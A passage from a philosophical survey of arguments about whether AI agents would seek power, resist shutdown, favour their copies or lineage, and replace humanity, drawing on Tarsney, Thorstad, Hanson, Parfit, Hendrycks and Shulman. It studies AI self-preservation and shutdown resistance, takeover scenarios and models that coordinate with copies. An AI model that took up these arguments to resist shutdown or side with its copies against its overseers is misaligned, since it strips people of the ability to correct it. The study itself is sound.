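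For the second definition, suppose the weaker position gives each of three outcomes a probability of one-third. In the stronger position, the agent can raise any one outcome to 40 per cent, which lowers the other two to 30. Whatever it wants, its favourite outcome is better than the average of the three, so it prefers the stronger position.

Gallow had warned that such results can be trivial. If "power" means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, it is obviously useful, in the same way that free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that his results also show when an agent would give something up for power. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the agent. If the weaker position is worth 0.5 and the stronger one 0.55, the agent would accept up to a 9 per cent risk of the worst outcome to reach the stronger position.

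Tarsney treats survival as a case of greater power. A destroyed agent can't influence anything, so only one set of probabilities over outcomes is left. A surviving agent could get the same set by doing nothing, and it usually has other options too. This supports step 3 of the argument without assuming anything about what the agent wants.

The support depends on the idealised assumption, which Tarsney acknowledges, that surviving and doing nothing has the same results as being destroyed. An AI that escapes shutdown and then sits idle still uses electricity, and its alarmed operators may do things they wouldn't have done if it had let them switch it off. If the AI's goal is for people to trust it, escaping gives it new options but takes away the option of keeping their trust.

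### Why power doesn't rank every choice

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof compares two positions, which we can illustrate with four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving an equal chance of each of the other three. In the second, it can give one outcome a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

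An agent that is easy to please might value three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. Its expected value is 1 in the first position, where it can rule out the bad outcome, and 5/6 in the second. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the others at 0. Its expected value is 1/3 in the first position and 1/2 in the second. Neither position is more powerful in a sense that would predict both agents' choices, so to predict which position agents will choose, we have to know something about what they tend to want.

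This matters less when one option would give an agent close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. In Tarsney's model, such power is at least as good for every agent as any other position. So an agent with a good chance of getting it may make large sacrifices or take large risks, unless it already expects to do well without that power. Tarsney thinks the same results may be of little use for predicting behaviour in a world of many competing agents, where no one can get that much power and trying is dangerous.

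### From useful to harmful

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three easily confused claims. The first is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. The second is that many agents are likely to pursue power. The third, the one that supports fears of catastrophe, is that many agents are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

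Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want to be paid each month, but few steal on a large scale and almost nobody tries to rule the world. That is partly because they would probably fail, but Thorstad thinks most people would also find ruling the world unappealing.

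Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds a difficulty in the claim that power or resources "promote" an agent's goals. One possible definition is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than doing nothing would. But suppose a job applicant will get the job if he does nothing and lose it if he does anything else, even send an email. Doing nothing guarantees him the job, yet it doesn't promote his goal by this definition, because it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

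Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. In his example, cooking and eating people would serve almost any goal a man called Brett might have better than eating poison would. This is no reason to fear Brett unless he is likely to face that choice. Similarly, gathering enormous resources would promote almost any goal compared with gathering none, but often not compared with gathering a moderate amount. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

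An agent with a modest goal could still have some use for more resources if they made success slightly more certain, as with Bostrom's example of an agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. But a slight gain gives the agent only a weak reason to gather resources, and gathering them has drawbacks. Sharadin considers another account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely, and argues that this doesn't support Bostrom's conclusion either.

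His argument has less force against self-preservation. AI systems may never have to choose between all the world's resources and none, but operators do switch them off, so an AI can face a choice between staying on and shutting down. It may also have other options, such as leaving good notes for its replacement. If the notes would let the replacement finish the job equally well, staying on promotes the goal no better than leaving notes.

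A defender of the catastrophic claim can say that AI won't share the scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing banks, because developers may fail to give it the goals they intended. Thorstad agrees that this will happen to some degree. But an AI that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea has the wrong goals without being a threat to humanity. To be a threat, an AI must have goals so wrong that it would accept humanity's loss of control to achieve them.

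He doubts that advanced AI will go wrong so badly, partly because language models already understand a good deal about morality. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused, saying this would cause unnecessary harm.

The exchange shows that the model could recognise an outrageous plan when someone described it, but it is weak evidence about what an AI agent would do when pursuing such a goal. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) himself separates moral understanding from moral motivation, and asks those who fear catastrophe to argue that the motivation will be missing. Tarsney would answer that we don't need to be sure it will be missing. He thinks a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks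 power would be more than enough to worry about.

### Counting the goals an agent could have had

Thorstad also challenges the theorem by Turner and colleagues that, for most ways of rearranging an agent's rewards, shutdown isn't the best outcome. He objects that they give little argument for moving from avoiding shutdown to gathering resources at other agents' expense. An AI might, for example, want to stay on to save whales rather than to take resources from others.

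His next objection changes the earlier toy example, in which shutdown was one of four possible end states. Suppose the designers replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a group of nine rooms that the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. There are now twelve possible end states, nine of them in Dreamland. By the same counting argument, most ways of assigning the rewards make Dreamland the best place to go.

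If this is right, designers can remove the danger just by adding harmless rooms. If that seems absurd, it is probably because a sensible agent would see nine rooms for counting sheep as much the same and value them alike, in which case the number of states isn't what matters. A defender of the theorem could reply that a running agent's other possible futures differ far more than the rooms do, so it is fair to count them separately. That is plausible, but it depends on an assumption about which differences agents care about.

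Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on others it might have had. Suppose he can help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. As in the toy example, he would prefer a different option under 18 of the 24 ways to assign these values, and here every other option is a crime. This doesn't make him likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing and his capacity to learn, which could not easily have led him to prefer a crime to helping her.

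Whether this reassures us about AI depends on how firmly training settles an AI's values. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) count only the goals compatible with an agent's training, which answers part of the objection. If training never gave an agent the chance to prevent its own shutdown, it may have left open how the agent would value doing so. Thorstad's objection is still fair when people apply the original theorem directly to a particular AI, because the theorem doesn't include training or designers with preferences.

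### Whether a rational agent may drop its goals

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), people are instrumentally rational insofar as they adopt suitable means to their ends. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that this kind of rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

One example is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. She refuses no cake while she has the goal, so she never fails to take the means to a goal she has.

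The best reply is that the agent makes its mistake when it decides not to protect its goal, while it still has that goal. A critic argues this in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, using another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. When she decides not to press it, she still wants a blue wall, and pressing the button is a necessary means to getting one, so the critic concludes that she is irrational at that moment.

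Southan answers that an agent can use its present goal to look ahead and still decide that failing at that goal won't matter once the goal has changed. The disagreement is then about whether an agent should judge its future by its present goal or by the goal it will have at the time. Suppose an agent can make 10 paperclips a day for two days, or make 10 today, then change its goal and make cakes tomorrow. If it judges both days by today's goal, changing reduces its total from 20 paperclips to 10. If it judges each day by the goal it will have on that day, it loses nothing by changing.

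Another critic in the discussion finds it strange that an agent using the second method would want to give itself a very easy goal. Southan says his argument doesn't depend on this method, because he claims only that giving up a goal leaves nothing unsatisfied, and doesn't predict that AI will give up its goals.

The critics seem to be right about goals that concern the world, since such goals cover tomorrow as well as today. The timing argument also seems to prove too much. An agent that lets its operators shut it down has no goals afterwards, so by the same reasoning it never fails at a goal it has, even if it could easily have finished its work before the shutdown.

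The argument works better for an agent that cares only about achieving whatever goal it has at the time. Southan also accepts that an AI might keep its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality, for example because its developers built it to care about them in a lasting way, as people do.

### Survival and lineage without power over others

Many of these objections concern how much power an agent would seek, but self-preservation often requires very little power. An AI that wants to finish a report by evening may have a reason to delay a shutdown until then but no use for power over people. So Thorstad's point that few agents would accept catastrophe for power doesn't show that few would resist being switched off. Likewise, an AI's resistance to shutdown wouldn't show that it wanted power over people.

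Survival is useful to an agent that must keep running to achieve its goals, can avoid shutdown without losing more than it gains, and has no equally good replacement. None of the four philosophical arguments refutes this. Gallow's and Thorstad's do undermine the attempt to infer from agency alone that an AI will meet these conditions. To draw that conclusion, we also have to know something about the AI's goals, how it got them and what else it could do.

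Gallow's reason for keeping one's desires also applies to lineage. Suppose an agent is about to shut down, and someone else will later choose between two outcomes whose values to the agent are random numbers between 0 and 1. A copy with the same desires will choose the better outcome, worth 2/3 on average, while a stranger with unrelated desires is equally likely to choose either, for an average of 1/2. The agent therefore has a reason to leave the choice to the copy, though here too the reason depends on shared desires rather than descent.

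If Southan and colleagues are right, this reason is also less secure, because a rational copy may give up the goal later. If an agent saw a 20 per cent chance that its copy would choose as a stranger would, it could expect only about 0.63 from leaving the choice to the copy.

Showing that an agent would oppose its rivals requires further assumptions. Thorstad's 2024 paper describes a model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares in which a superintelligent agent moves resources between regions of the universe. The agent is willing to drain a region whose condition it doesn't care about, and prefers to if it can use the resources better elsewhere. But this result depends on assuming that the agent is indifferent to the region, which is the point in dispute.

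Tarsney gives a case in which power involves no rivalry. Some friends are ordering a pizza, and all of them want mushrooms and green peppers. They are so deferential that if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. So each has complete power over the pizza, and this leaves no one worse off. If the friends wanted different toppings and refused to give way, a friend could get their preferred pizza only if the others couldn't prevent it. Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power for oneself means taking it from others.

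## Hanson's view that evolved agents fear rivals but favour descendants

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, the economist Robin Hanson says that evolved things have a robust tendency to be wary of rivals that exist alongside them, even similar ones, and to indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He counts future AI among our descendants, so he thinks the tendency to protect one's own lineage is a reason to support AI. People who apply step 6 to AI usually put humans and AI on opposite sides, which Hanson thinks is a mistake.

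He argues for this at greater length in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of a person code for their behaviour and that of their descendants. These were once mostly DNA, but he says most have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. People want AI to share their world, so they are giving it tendencies towards things like laughter, friendship, law and democracy. When AI helps to build better AI, it will tend to pass these on. He concludes that AI carries our genes, and that an instinct to fight it because it is strange is "a huge evolutionary mistake".

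In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson writes that descendants have always become more capable than their living ancestors, changed their own values without permission and eventually been able to win most conflicts, and that ancestors have made great sacrifices for them anyway. He expects AI to follow the same pattern, and says that people could prevent this only by acquiring unprecedented power over their descendants.

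### What counts as a descendant

Hanson says he uses the word "descendants" literally. In his general version of Darwin's theory, selection favours a tendency to cause similar future things that have the same tendency, and those future things are descendants. Something can leave descendants by lasting, by making the things around it more like itself or, most importantly, by creating new things like itself. A woman whose neighbours copy her habits has cultural descendants among them, even though she hasn't changed their DNA.

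Hanson tests the definition on some odd cases. If you kick pebbles and they knock other pebbles in the same direction, the moving pebbles are technically your descendants, but not very valuable ones, because they share few of your features and friction soon stops them. An avalanche lasts longer, but it also ends. A computer virus that spreads copies of itself forms a lineage of descendants too, though it will probably die out soon unless it can vary its copies. A novel resembles its author in some ways, and if it leads other writers to write similar novels, those writers and their books are also the author's descendants.

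By this definition everyone has a huge number of descendants, so Hanson needs a way to choose among them. He thinks the ones most worth indulging inherit more of your features, need your support most, do the least harm to your other descendants and are likely to spread widely in many circumstances. He expects advanced AI to be especially worth indulging, but people who fear AI doubt that it will do little harm to our other descendants. An AI that killed everyone's grandchildren would do badly by Hanson's own standard, however much of our culture it had inherited.

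### Siding with humans against AI

In *Fertile Factions*, Hanson argues that opposing AI is usually a mistake even for someone who wants to spread their own traits. He calls a faction "fertile" if its members carry more of your genes or memes (pieces of culture that spread between people) than other people do. Religions, nations and professions can be fertile, but your generation isn't, because later generations should carry your traits as well. Hanson suspects that people evolved habits of supporting particular fertile factions and then extended them to anyone who seems similar.

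Hanson thinks factions opposed to expansion into new territory are generally infertile. One of his examples is a group of Earth dwellers who want to ban anyone from leaving, for fear that people in space will eventually dominate. Another is a group opposed to "mirror" humans, whose biochemicals would be mirror images of ours and who would be immune to ordinary diseases. A ban would increase your share of the future population only if you expected to be worse than average at getting your traits into the new territory. He says the same about opposing AI.

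Suppose human culture amounts to 100 units, one of which carries your traits, and AI then adds 900 units. If 1 per cent of the new units carry your traits, your share stays at 1 per cent and your total rises from one unit to ten. If only 0.05 per cent do, your share falls to about 0.15 per cent, but your total still rises to 1.45. If AI instead replaced the human units, at that rate you would be left with 0.45 units, less than half of what you started with. Hanson's argument works best when AI adds to human civilisation, but many of his opponents fear that AI will replace it.

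One of Hanson's readers also objects that artificial minds might be completely alien, in which case supporting them would end our memes instead of spreading them. Even if the first AI resembled us, the successors it designed might not, as in Harris's model.

In his comparison with space, Hanson accepts that it might make sense to promote your own side once Earth people and space people coexist, but he objects to hostility before the other side exists. However, if we can foresee a conflict, we have reason to prepare before it starts.

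An agent that descends from you can also be your rival if its success comes at your expense, as when a prince seizes his father's throne. Hanson himself says in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that human descendants with very different values may live alongside us, come into conflict with us and be more powerful than us.

### Which lineage, and why care about it?

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memetics, argues that Hanson confuses different forms of inheritance. AI will probably inherit our memes, but it won't inherit our DNA unless people work hard to preserve it. The post compares a human to a menagerie because each of us contains many separate lines of inheritance, such as those of our gut bacteria. On this view, resisting AI is part of a competition between two lineages rather than an evolutionary mistake.

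Some of Hanson's readers object that biologists would not use "descendant" so broadly, but this objection is weak by itself because Lewontin's conditions for selection don't specify a mechanism of inheritance. The objection about separate lineages is stronger, because Hanson appeals to instincts that evolved in a particular lineage. Suppose some birds adopt chicks at random from the whole population and raise fewer of their own as a result. If the chicks learn their songs, the birds gain descendants in Hanson's sense. But by Hamilton's rule, genes for random adoption wouldn't spread, because the adopted chicks are no more likely than other chicks to carry them. So an instinct to indulge genetic offspring needn't extend to cultural offspring.

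Another reader asks why we should care about having AI descendants. Many people care about having human descendants because instinct and tradition have led them to, but calling AIs "descendants" doesn't extend that concern to them. If a therapsid, one of the extinct ancestors of mammals, could foresee that its line would lead to mice in 200 million years, natural selection would give it no reason to be pleased, or to mind if similar animals descended from a lizard instead. An "evolutionary mistake" is an action that fails to spread some trait, and it is a mistake from your point of view only if you want that trait to spread.

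### The charge of "othering"

Hanson also has an argument that doesn't depend on what selection favours. His 2012 comment on "Intelligence Explosion" said that worries about AI depend little on how artificial our descendants are. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), he asks why people are so willing to "other" AI, or treat it as an alien outsider. He blames prejudice against metal minds and fear of change. He made the charge again in "Don't Other AIs", a September 2026 post on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*.

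Hanson points out that future humans will also differ from us. Human cultures are very flexible, and over the past 100,000 years they have changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy. He expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. If so, our human descendants would soon have values very different from ours, even without AI.

In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's reconstruction of Hanson's argument, people fear future AI more than future humans because they think AI is more likely to kill people and seize power, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson thinks neither is true, so the extra fear must be arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group.

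Carlsmith thinks Hanson gives too little support for his claims about AI. Training AI to fit into the human economy might not give it human values, and laws might stop protecting people once AI had most of the power. People can also fear AI without disliking silicon. Yudkowsky, for instance, fears AI but is willing to care about the welfare of digital minds. Some differences are also good reasons for fear. For example, you aren't prejudiced if you keep your children away from someone because he likes to murder people.

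Carlsmith finds the point about future humans more interesting. Suppose human values drift so far that our descendants create a world we would find worthless, even after careful reflection. If we care about the future, this gives us a reason to try to influence human values as well, rather than a reason to worry less about AI.

Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't replace us with people more like themselves. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. Even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad nobody had prevented them from existing. A better test is whether the Greeks would approve of us if they thought it over. Perhaps Aristotle would come to agree that slavery is wrong. But Hanson doubts that values change mainly through reasoning, so he can't rely on this answer. Carlsmith still shares some of Hanson's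 discomfort about controlling what future people value, and thinks those who worry about AI should take it seriously.

Carlsmith's reply is convincing on the charge of prejudice. If AI is more likely than future humans to kill people, it is reasonable to fear it more, so Hanson first has to show that AI isn't more likely to do so. He has a better case against assuming that all AI will be on one side. Intelligent people don't band together against everyone else, and Hanson expects artificial minds to join human religions, professions and ideologies. Conflicts might then divide humans from other humans and AIs from other AIs.

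### Those who welcome AI successors

Some people go further than Hanson and say that humanity should hand the world over to AI. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes a Vox definition of AI successionists as people who see AI as our rightful heir and would accept human extinction. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who compares AI to children we teach but who eventually become their own beings. Daniel Faggella's podcast *The Trajectory* has a series on how to define and create a "worthy successor", and Hanson has appeared on it.

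The best argument for this view starts from the widely accepted idea that race and sex are not good reasons to care less about someone's suffering. If an AI can suffer or be happy, what its mind is made of doesn't seem to be a good reason either. A world of AI with better lives than ours might then be a better world. Some people also feel no more attached to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to the AI of that time, because they expect to have little in common with either. Succession also wouldn't have to be violent. Someone who had known and admired an AI for decades might freely choose it as their heir instead of having children.

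But this argument doesn't show that the AI that people actually build would have good lives. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a post from September 2026, points out that anyone who wants a flourishing successor still has to give the AI the right goals. Otherwise it may pursue something arbitrary that benefits neither humans nor AI.

Kulveit adds that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so replacing humanity would probably require force or trickery. He also argues that we understand consciousness and value so poorly that we might irreversibly destroy something important without knowing it. Someone who doesn't favour humans could accept both objections.

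Torres warns that many people who reject AI successionism still want our species to be replaced, but by transformed humans, such as people who have uploaded their minds to computers. Others hope that ordinary humans and their successors will coexist, but Torres doubts this would last, because the successors could find better uses for the resources that humans consume.

Some people who expect AI to take control don't welcome it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with a man building AI at a large company who thought humanity would permanently lose power to a superintelligence. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he feared it less than everyone dying.

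### Favouring one's own kind

Nina Panickssery rejects successionism because she prefers her own kind. She agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that requires biological humans, but she doesn't think her preference depends on such a definition. She wouldn't let anyone kill or sterilise her family to replace them with people who were smarter, kinder and happier. She could accept gradual change if each generation came from the last and endorsed the next, as when apes evolved into humans. She compares AI succession to a scenario in which apes raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become intelligent and good, peacefully sterilise the apes and take over.

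One critic answers that he also has an inborn desire to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. An innate preference isn't necessarily one we should act on. Panickssery's defenders can say that a desire for revenge gets in the way of other things we want, while love of family mostly doesn't. But favouring humans could also get in the way, for example if we want every being that can suffer to have a good life.

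Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, similarly distinguishes gradual change from replacement. The bioethicist Nick Agar argued in 2010 that our values are anchored in what we are, so we have no reason to want to become something else. Hughes thinks this argument fails against gradually enhancing humans but is strong against creating alien machine minds.

Hendrycks, who developed the argument from selection, has tried to turn partiality into a general theory. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who want as much wellbeing as possible no matter whose it is, might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AI. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) proposes a theory in which an agent judges an outcome by adding up c × w for everyone affected, where w is an individual's wellbeing and c is how closely that individual is connected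 to the agent's own pattern of information.

Suppose your connectedness is 0.4 to a friend and 0.1 to an AI. A gain of 10 units for your friend counts as 4, and a gain of 30 for the AI counts as 3, so you should help your friend. If the AI would gain more than 40 units, you should help the AI instead. Connectedness plays a role like that of relatedness in Hamilton's rule, but here it is meant to determine what agents have reason to do. An AI that used the same formula would give great weight to its copies.

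*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a September 2026 post, objects that similarity can be morally trivial. If some psychological process happened to produce white skin, the theory would imply that white people should care a little more about one another. It would also give no weight to a suffering creature whose pattern had nothing in common with theirs. The post adds that a table in Hendrycks's paper seems to give the family dog about 75 per cent as much weight as all strangers from different cultures combined.

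### From "any agent would" to "humans may"

Even if every agent would protect its own line, it wouldn't follow that humans are permitted to protect theirs. Male lions kill other males' cubs, but that doesn't permit a man to kill his stepchildren. If humans couldn't help favouring their own line, that might at least excuse them, but people adopt children, leave money to strangers and decide not to have children at all.

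The argument can reveal inconsistency. If an AI's defenders say it may resist shutdown because any agent may protect itself, they can't condemn people for resisting the AI to protect themselves. Likewise, anyone who thinks parents may favour their children but humanity may not favour humans has to explain the difference.

However, if every agent may defend itself against rivals, so may AI. According to one essay against successionism, you may defend your part of the universe and hold your goals simply because they are yours. A reader asks why AI shouldn't adopt the same attitude and take everything. Two runners may both try to win a race, but that doesn't tell us which of them should win. To conclude that AI should give way, we need a reason that doesn't apply equally to both sides, such as Kulveit's point that most people haven't agreed to be replaced.

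Partiality also has limits. A mother may pay for her own child's treatment instead of a stranger's, but she may not steal the stranger's kidney. Similarly, refusing to build a successor is easier to justify than destroying one that already exists. Hanson says future AI doesn't exist yet, so we shouldn't treat it as a rival. But if it doesn't exist, deciding not to build it seems to wrong nobody. Once an AI exists and can suffer, people would need a better reason for harming it than that it isn't human.

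## Would an agent treat a copy as itself?

Hanson and his critics disagree about whether AI belongs to humanity's lineage, but if anything belongs to an agent's lineage, an exact copy should. The copy has the same design as the original and, at the moment of copying, the same memories and goals. Even so, whether the agent has a reason to protect the copy, or to give way to it, depends on what the agent's goal is about.

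### Three agents and their copies

Suppose three agents each have an exact copy already running. The first wants a cure for a disease and doesn't care who finds it. The second wants to be the one that wins a chess tournament, which is an indexical goal. The third has to deliver one report by this evening. Each agent values complete success at 100 units.

Either copy of the medical researcher has a 90 per cent chance of finding the cure if it works alone. Together they have only a 92 per cent chance, because exact copies tend to miss the same ideas. The chess player has a 90 per cent chance of winning if its copy stays out of the tournament and 45 per cent if its copy plays, since the two are equally strong. Either copy of the report writer is certain to finish on time. The fifth column assumes the original will certainly shut down unless it pays, and the last column assumes the copy will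 keep running unless the original pays.

| The agent's goal | Both run | Only the copy runs | Only the original runs | Most the original should pay to avoid its own shutdown | Most it should pay to have the copy shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cure | 92 | 90 | 90 | 2 units | nothing |
| "That I win" | 45 | 0 | 90 | 45 units | 45 units |
| One report by this evening | 100 | 100 | 100 | nothing | nothing |

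The medical researcher would lose 90 units by shutting down if it had no copy, but only two if it had one. The chess player has as much reason to get rid of its copy as to save itself, and its copy has the same reason to get rid of the original. The report writer has no reason to prefer either outcome, though it would have a slight reason to stay on until evening if the copy might crash.

A program trained to win games might develop the goal that it wins, or the goal that any program like it wins. Both goals lead to the same moves as long as only one copy plays, so it could be hard to tell in advance which one an AI has.

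### A dilemma between copies

Even copies that each want something for themselves may be able to cooperate. The usual test is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) gives a version with money. Each player may take or leave $1,000, and receives $1 million if the other player leaves theirs. If both leave the $1,000, each gets $1 million. If both take it, each gets $1,000. If only one takes it, that player gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

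Two copies of an agent choose in separate rooms whether to take or leave some money. Each knows that the other is an exact copy, and each wants money only for itself. If they wanted to maximise their combined winnings, they would face no dilemma, because leaving the money adds $1 million to the total and taking it adds only $1,000.

Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act that will cause the best result. Nothing the agent does now can affect its copy's choice, so taking the money leaves it $1,000 better off whatever the copy does. Lewis accepts this reasoning however alike the players are, even if they are certain to decide alike. Two agents that follow the theory therefore both take the money and get $1,000 each.

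Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. If the agent leaves the money, its copy has almost certainly left it too, so the agent can expect about $1 million. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) recommends the same choice for a different reason. In this theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Its copy computes the same function, so either both leave the money or both take it.

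The evidential and functional theories differ on correlations that don't come from shared reasoning. In one example, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A functional agent smokes because, unlike a copy's choice, whether it has the lesion doesn't depend on the outcome of its reasoning.

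The theories can disagree even if the copy is inexact. Let q be the probability that both players make the same choice. An agent that leaves the money can then expect q × $1 million, and one that takes it can expect (1 − q) × $1 million plus $1,000. Leaving it has the higher expected value if q is above 0.5005, so even a very poor copy is enough. The threshold is higher when betrayal pays relatively more. Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985) uses a game in which two cooperators get $3 each, two betrayers get $1 each, and a lone betrayer gets $5 while the cooperator gets nothing. For cooperating to have the higher expected value in this game, q must be above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers agents whose decisions are 80 per cent correlated, which it treats as an 80 per cent chance of matching. In Hofstadter's game,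 cooperating would then be worth $2.40 and betraying $1.80.

Hofstadter calls players "superrational" if they rely on one another to reason alike and take this into account when they choose. He compares them to two schoolchildren in different counties who both divide 507 by 13. Neither child influences the other, but both should get 39. In 1983 he invited 20 friends to choose one move each, cooperate or betray, and play it against all the others. Fourteen betrayed and earned $43 each, and six cooperated and earned $15 each. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57. Some of the cooperators had reasons other than superrationality. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to report that he had betrayed anyone. Hofstadter's friends could reasonably doubt that the others would think as they did, but exact copies have much less reason to doubt this.

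Yudkowsky and Soares judge a decision theory by how well its followers do, and by that standard causal agents do badly against their copies. Defenders of causal decision theory answer that some situations reward irrational people. The dispute matters less if an agent can prepare before anyone copies it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in a similar problem a causal agent would gladly bind itself in advance. A causal agent that expected to play against its own copy would likewise want to commit to leaving the money, because the copy would inherit the commitment.

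An agent that cooperates with its copy doesn't necessarily care about it. Suppose a coin toss decides the copy's move, but the copy still keeps its winnings. The agent's choice is then unconnected to the copy's move, so all three theories tell a self-interested agent to take the $1,000. An agent that cared enough about the copy's winnings would still leave the money. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, found that six of nine language models always betrayed a player they believed to be 0 per cent similar to them and always cooperated with one they believed to be 100 per cent similar. In their written reasoning, the models mostly discussed their own payoffs and the chance of matching choices, and rarely the players' combined welfare.

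Thinking alike doesn't help copies when only one of them can have what they all want. Hofstadter imagines 20 people who may each claim a prize, which nobody receives if more than one person claims it. If they all reach the same definite answer, either everyone claims the prize or no one does. The best they can do is each claim it with a probability of 1 in 20, which gives about a 38 per cent chance that exactly one person will. Twenty copies that each wanted the last free processor would have the same problem, unless they could use some difference between them, such as serial numbers, to decide who got it.

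### Parfit on what matters in survival

An agent that wants to survive might be wrong to count its copy as someone else. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) discusses a case in which surgeons divide his brain and put each half into a new body. Both of the resulting people have his character and seem to remember his life. He either doesn't survive, survives as one of them, or survives as both.

It is hard to believe that he doesn't survive. People have lived with half their brains destroyed, so he would presumably survive if the surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other. When both transplants succeed, Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" But he can't be only one of the two resulting people, because nothing favours either. It is also hard to say that he is both, because they are different people who could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise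 each other if they met.

Parfit concludes that his relation to each of the two people who result from the operation contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, even though he is not identical to either. What matters is mainly psychological continuity, which includes links of memory, intention and character. Regarding the operation as death would be like thinking that a drug that doubled your years of life would kill you. The only difference is that after the operation the extra years are lived at the same time as the others.

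Lewis tried to preserve the common-sense view that identity matters. On his account, two people can share part of their lives, as two roads can share a stretch before they separate. Parfit (1976) rejected this defence in *Lewis, Perry, and what matters*, arguing that psychological continuity and identity can't always coincide because continuity, unlike identity, comes in degrees and can connect one person with several.

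Parfit's argument applies most directly to an agent that is about to be copied, because its future will continue in both versions. Once the copy is running, the agent may lose something if it is shut down. Suppose someone makes the copy at noon and shuts down the original at one o'clock. The copy continues the agent as it was at noon but lacks the original's last hour, which on Parfit's view is a small loss. After a year of separate lives, the loss would be much larger.

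In Hendrycks's theory, an agent should care about others according to how much of its own pattern of information they carry. In a simplified version, all the agents that carry a piece of information share the credit for it equally. Suppose two identical copies each have a wellbeing of one unit. Each gets credit for half the pattern, so their wellbeing, weighted by credit, totals one. If one shuts down, the other gets all the credit, and the total is still one. But if a tenth of the original's pattern consists of memories that its copy lacks, shutting down the original reduces the total to 0.9 from the original's point of view. Little is therefore lost if one is deleted just after copying, but more is lost as their memories diverge. Hendrycks accepts that a copy with enough history of its own may have a reason to resist deletion.

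Even so, an agent might not care about its copies. Parfit argues against people whose fear of division is inconsistent or rests on a false belief. If a program's goal refers to one numbered process on one computer, its copy can't achieve that goal for it, and the program needn't have any false belief about that process.

### Groups whose members accept deletion

Selection may favour agents that are willing to give way to their copies, even if some agents refuse. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, makes this argument about emulations, which are programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. He uses "superorganism" for a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

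A superorganism of emulations could save a member at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete that copy afterwards, so it would never have to employ a tired worker. It could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep those that learned best and delete the rest. Emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape.

Shulman expects an unregulated market to favour superorganisms. Emulations are cheap to copy, so their number would grow until their wages barely covered the computing power they used. Suppose an ordinary emulation earns 100 units a day and pays 100 for computing power, while a member of a superorganism does enough extra work to earn 110. If the superorganism offers 105 for the same computing power, the ordinary emulation can no longer afford to run. As with sterile ants, selection can favour a lineage whose members don't protect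 themselves.

Such a group could be a very dangerous rival. Shulman imagines a war in which either side could destroy the other by striking first, but would lose 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. Individuals who cared about themselves would see this as a 90 per cent chance of death, while a superorganism would see it as a temporary loss of members it could replace once it had built new hardware.

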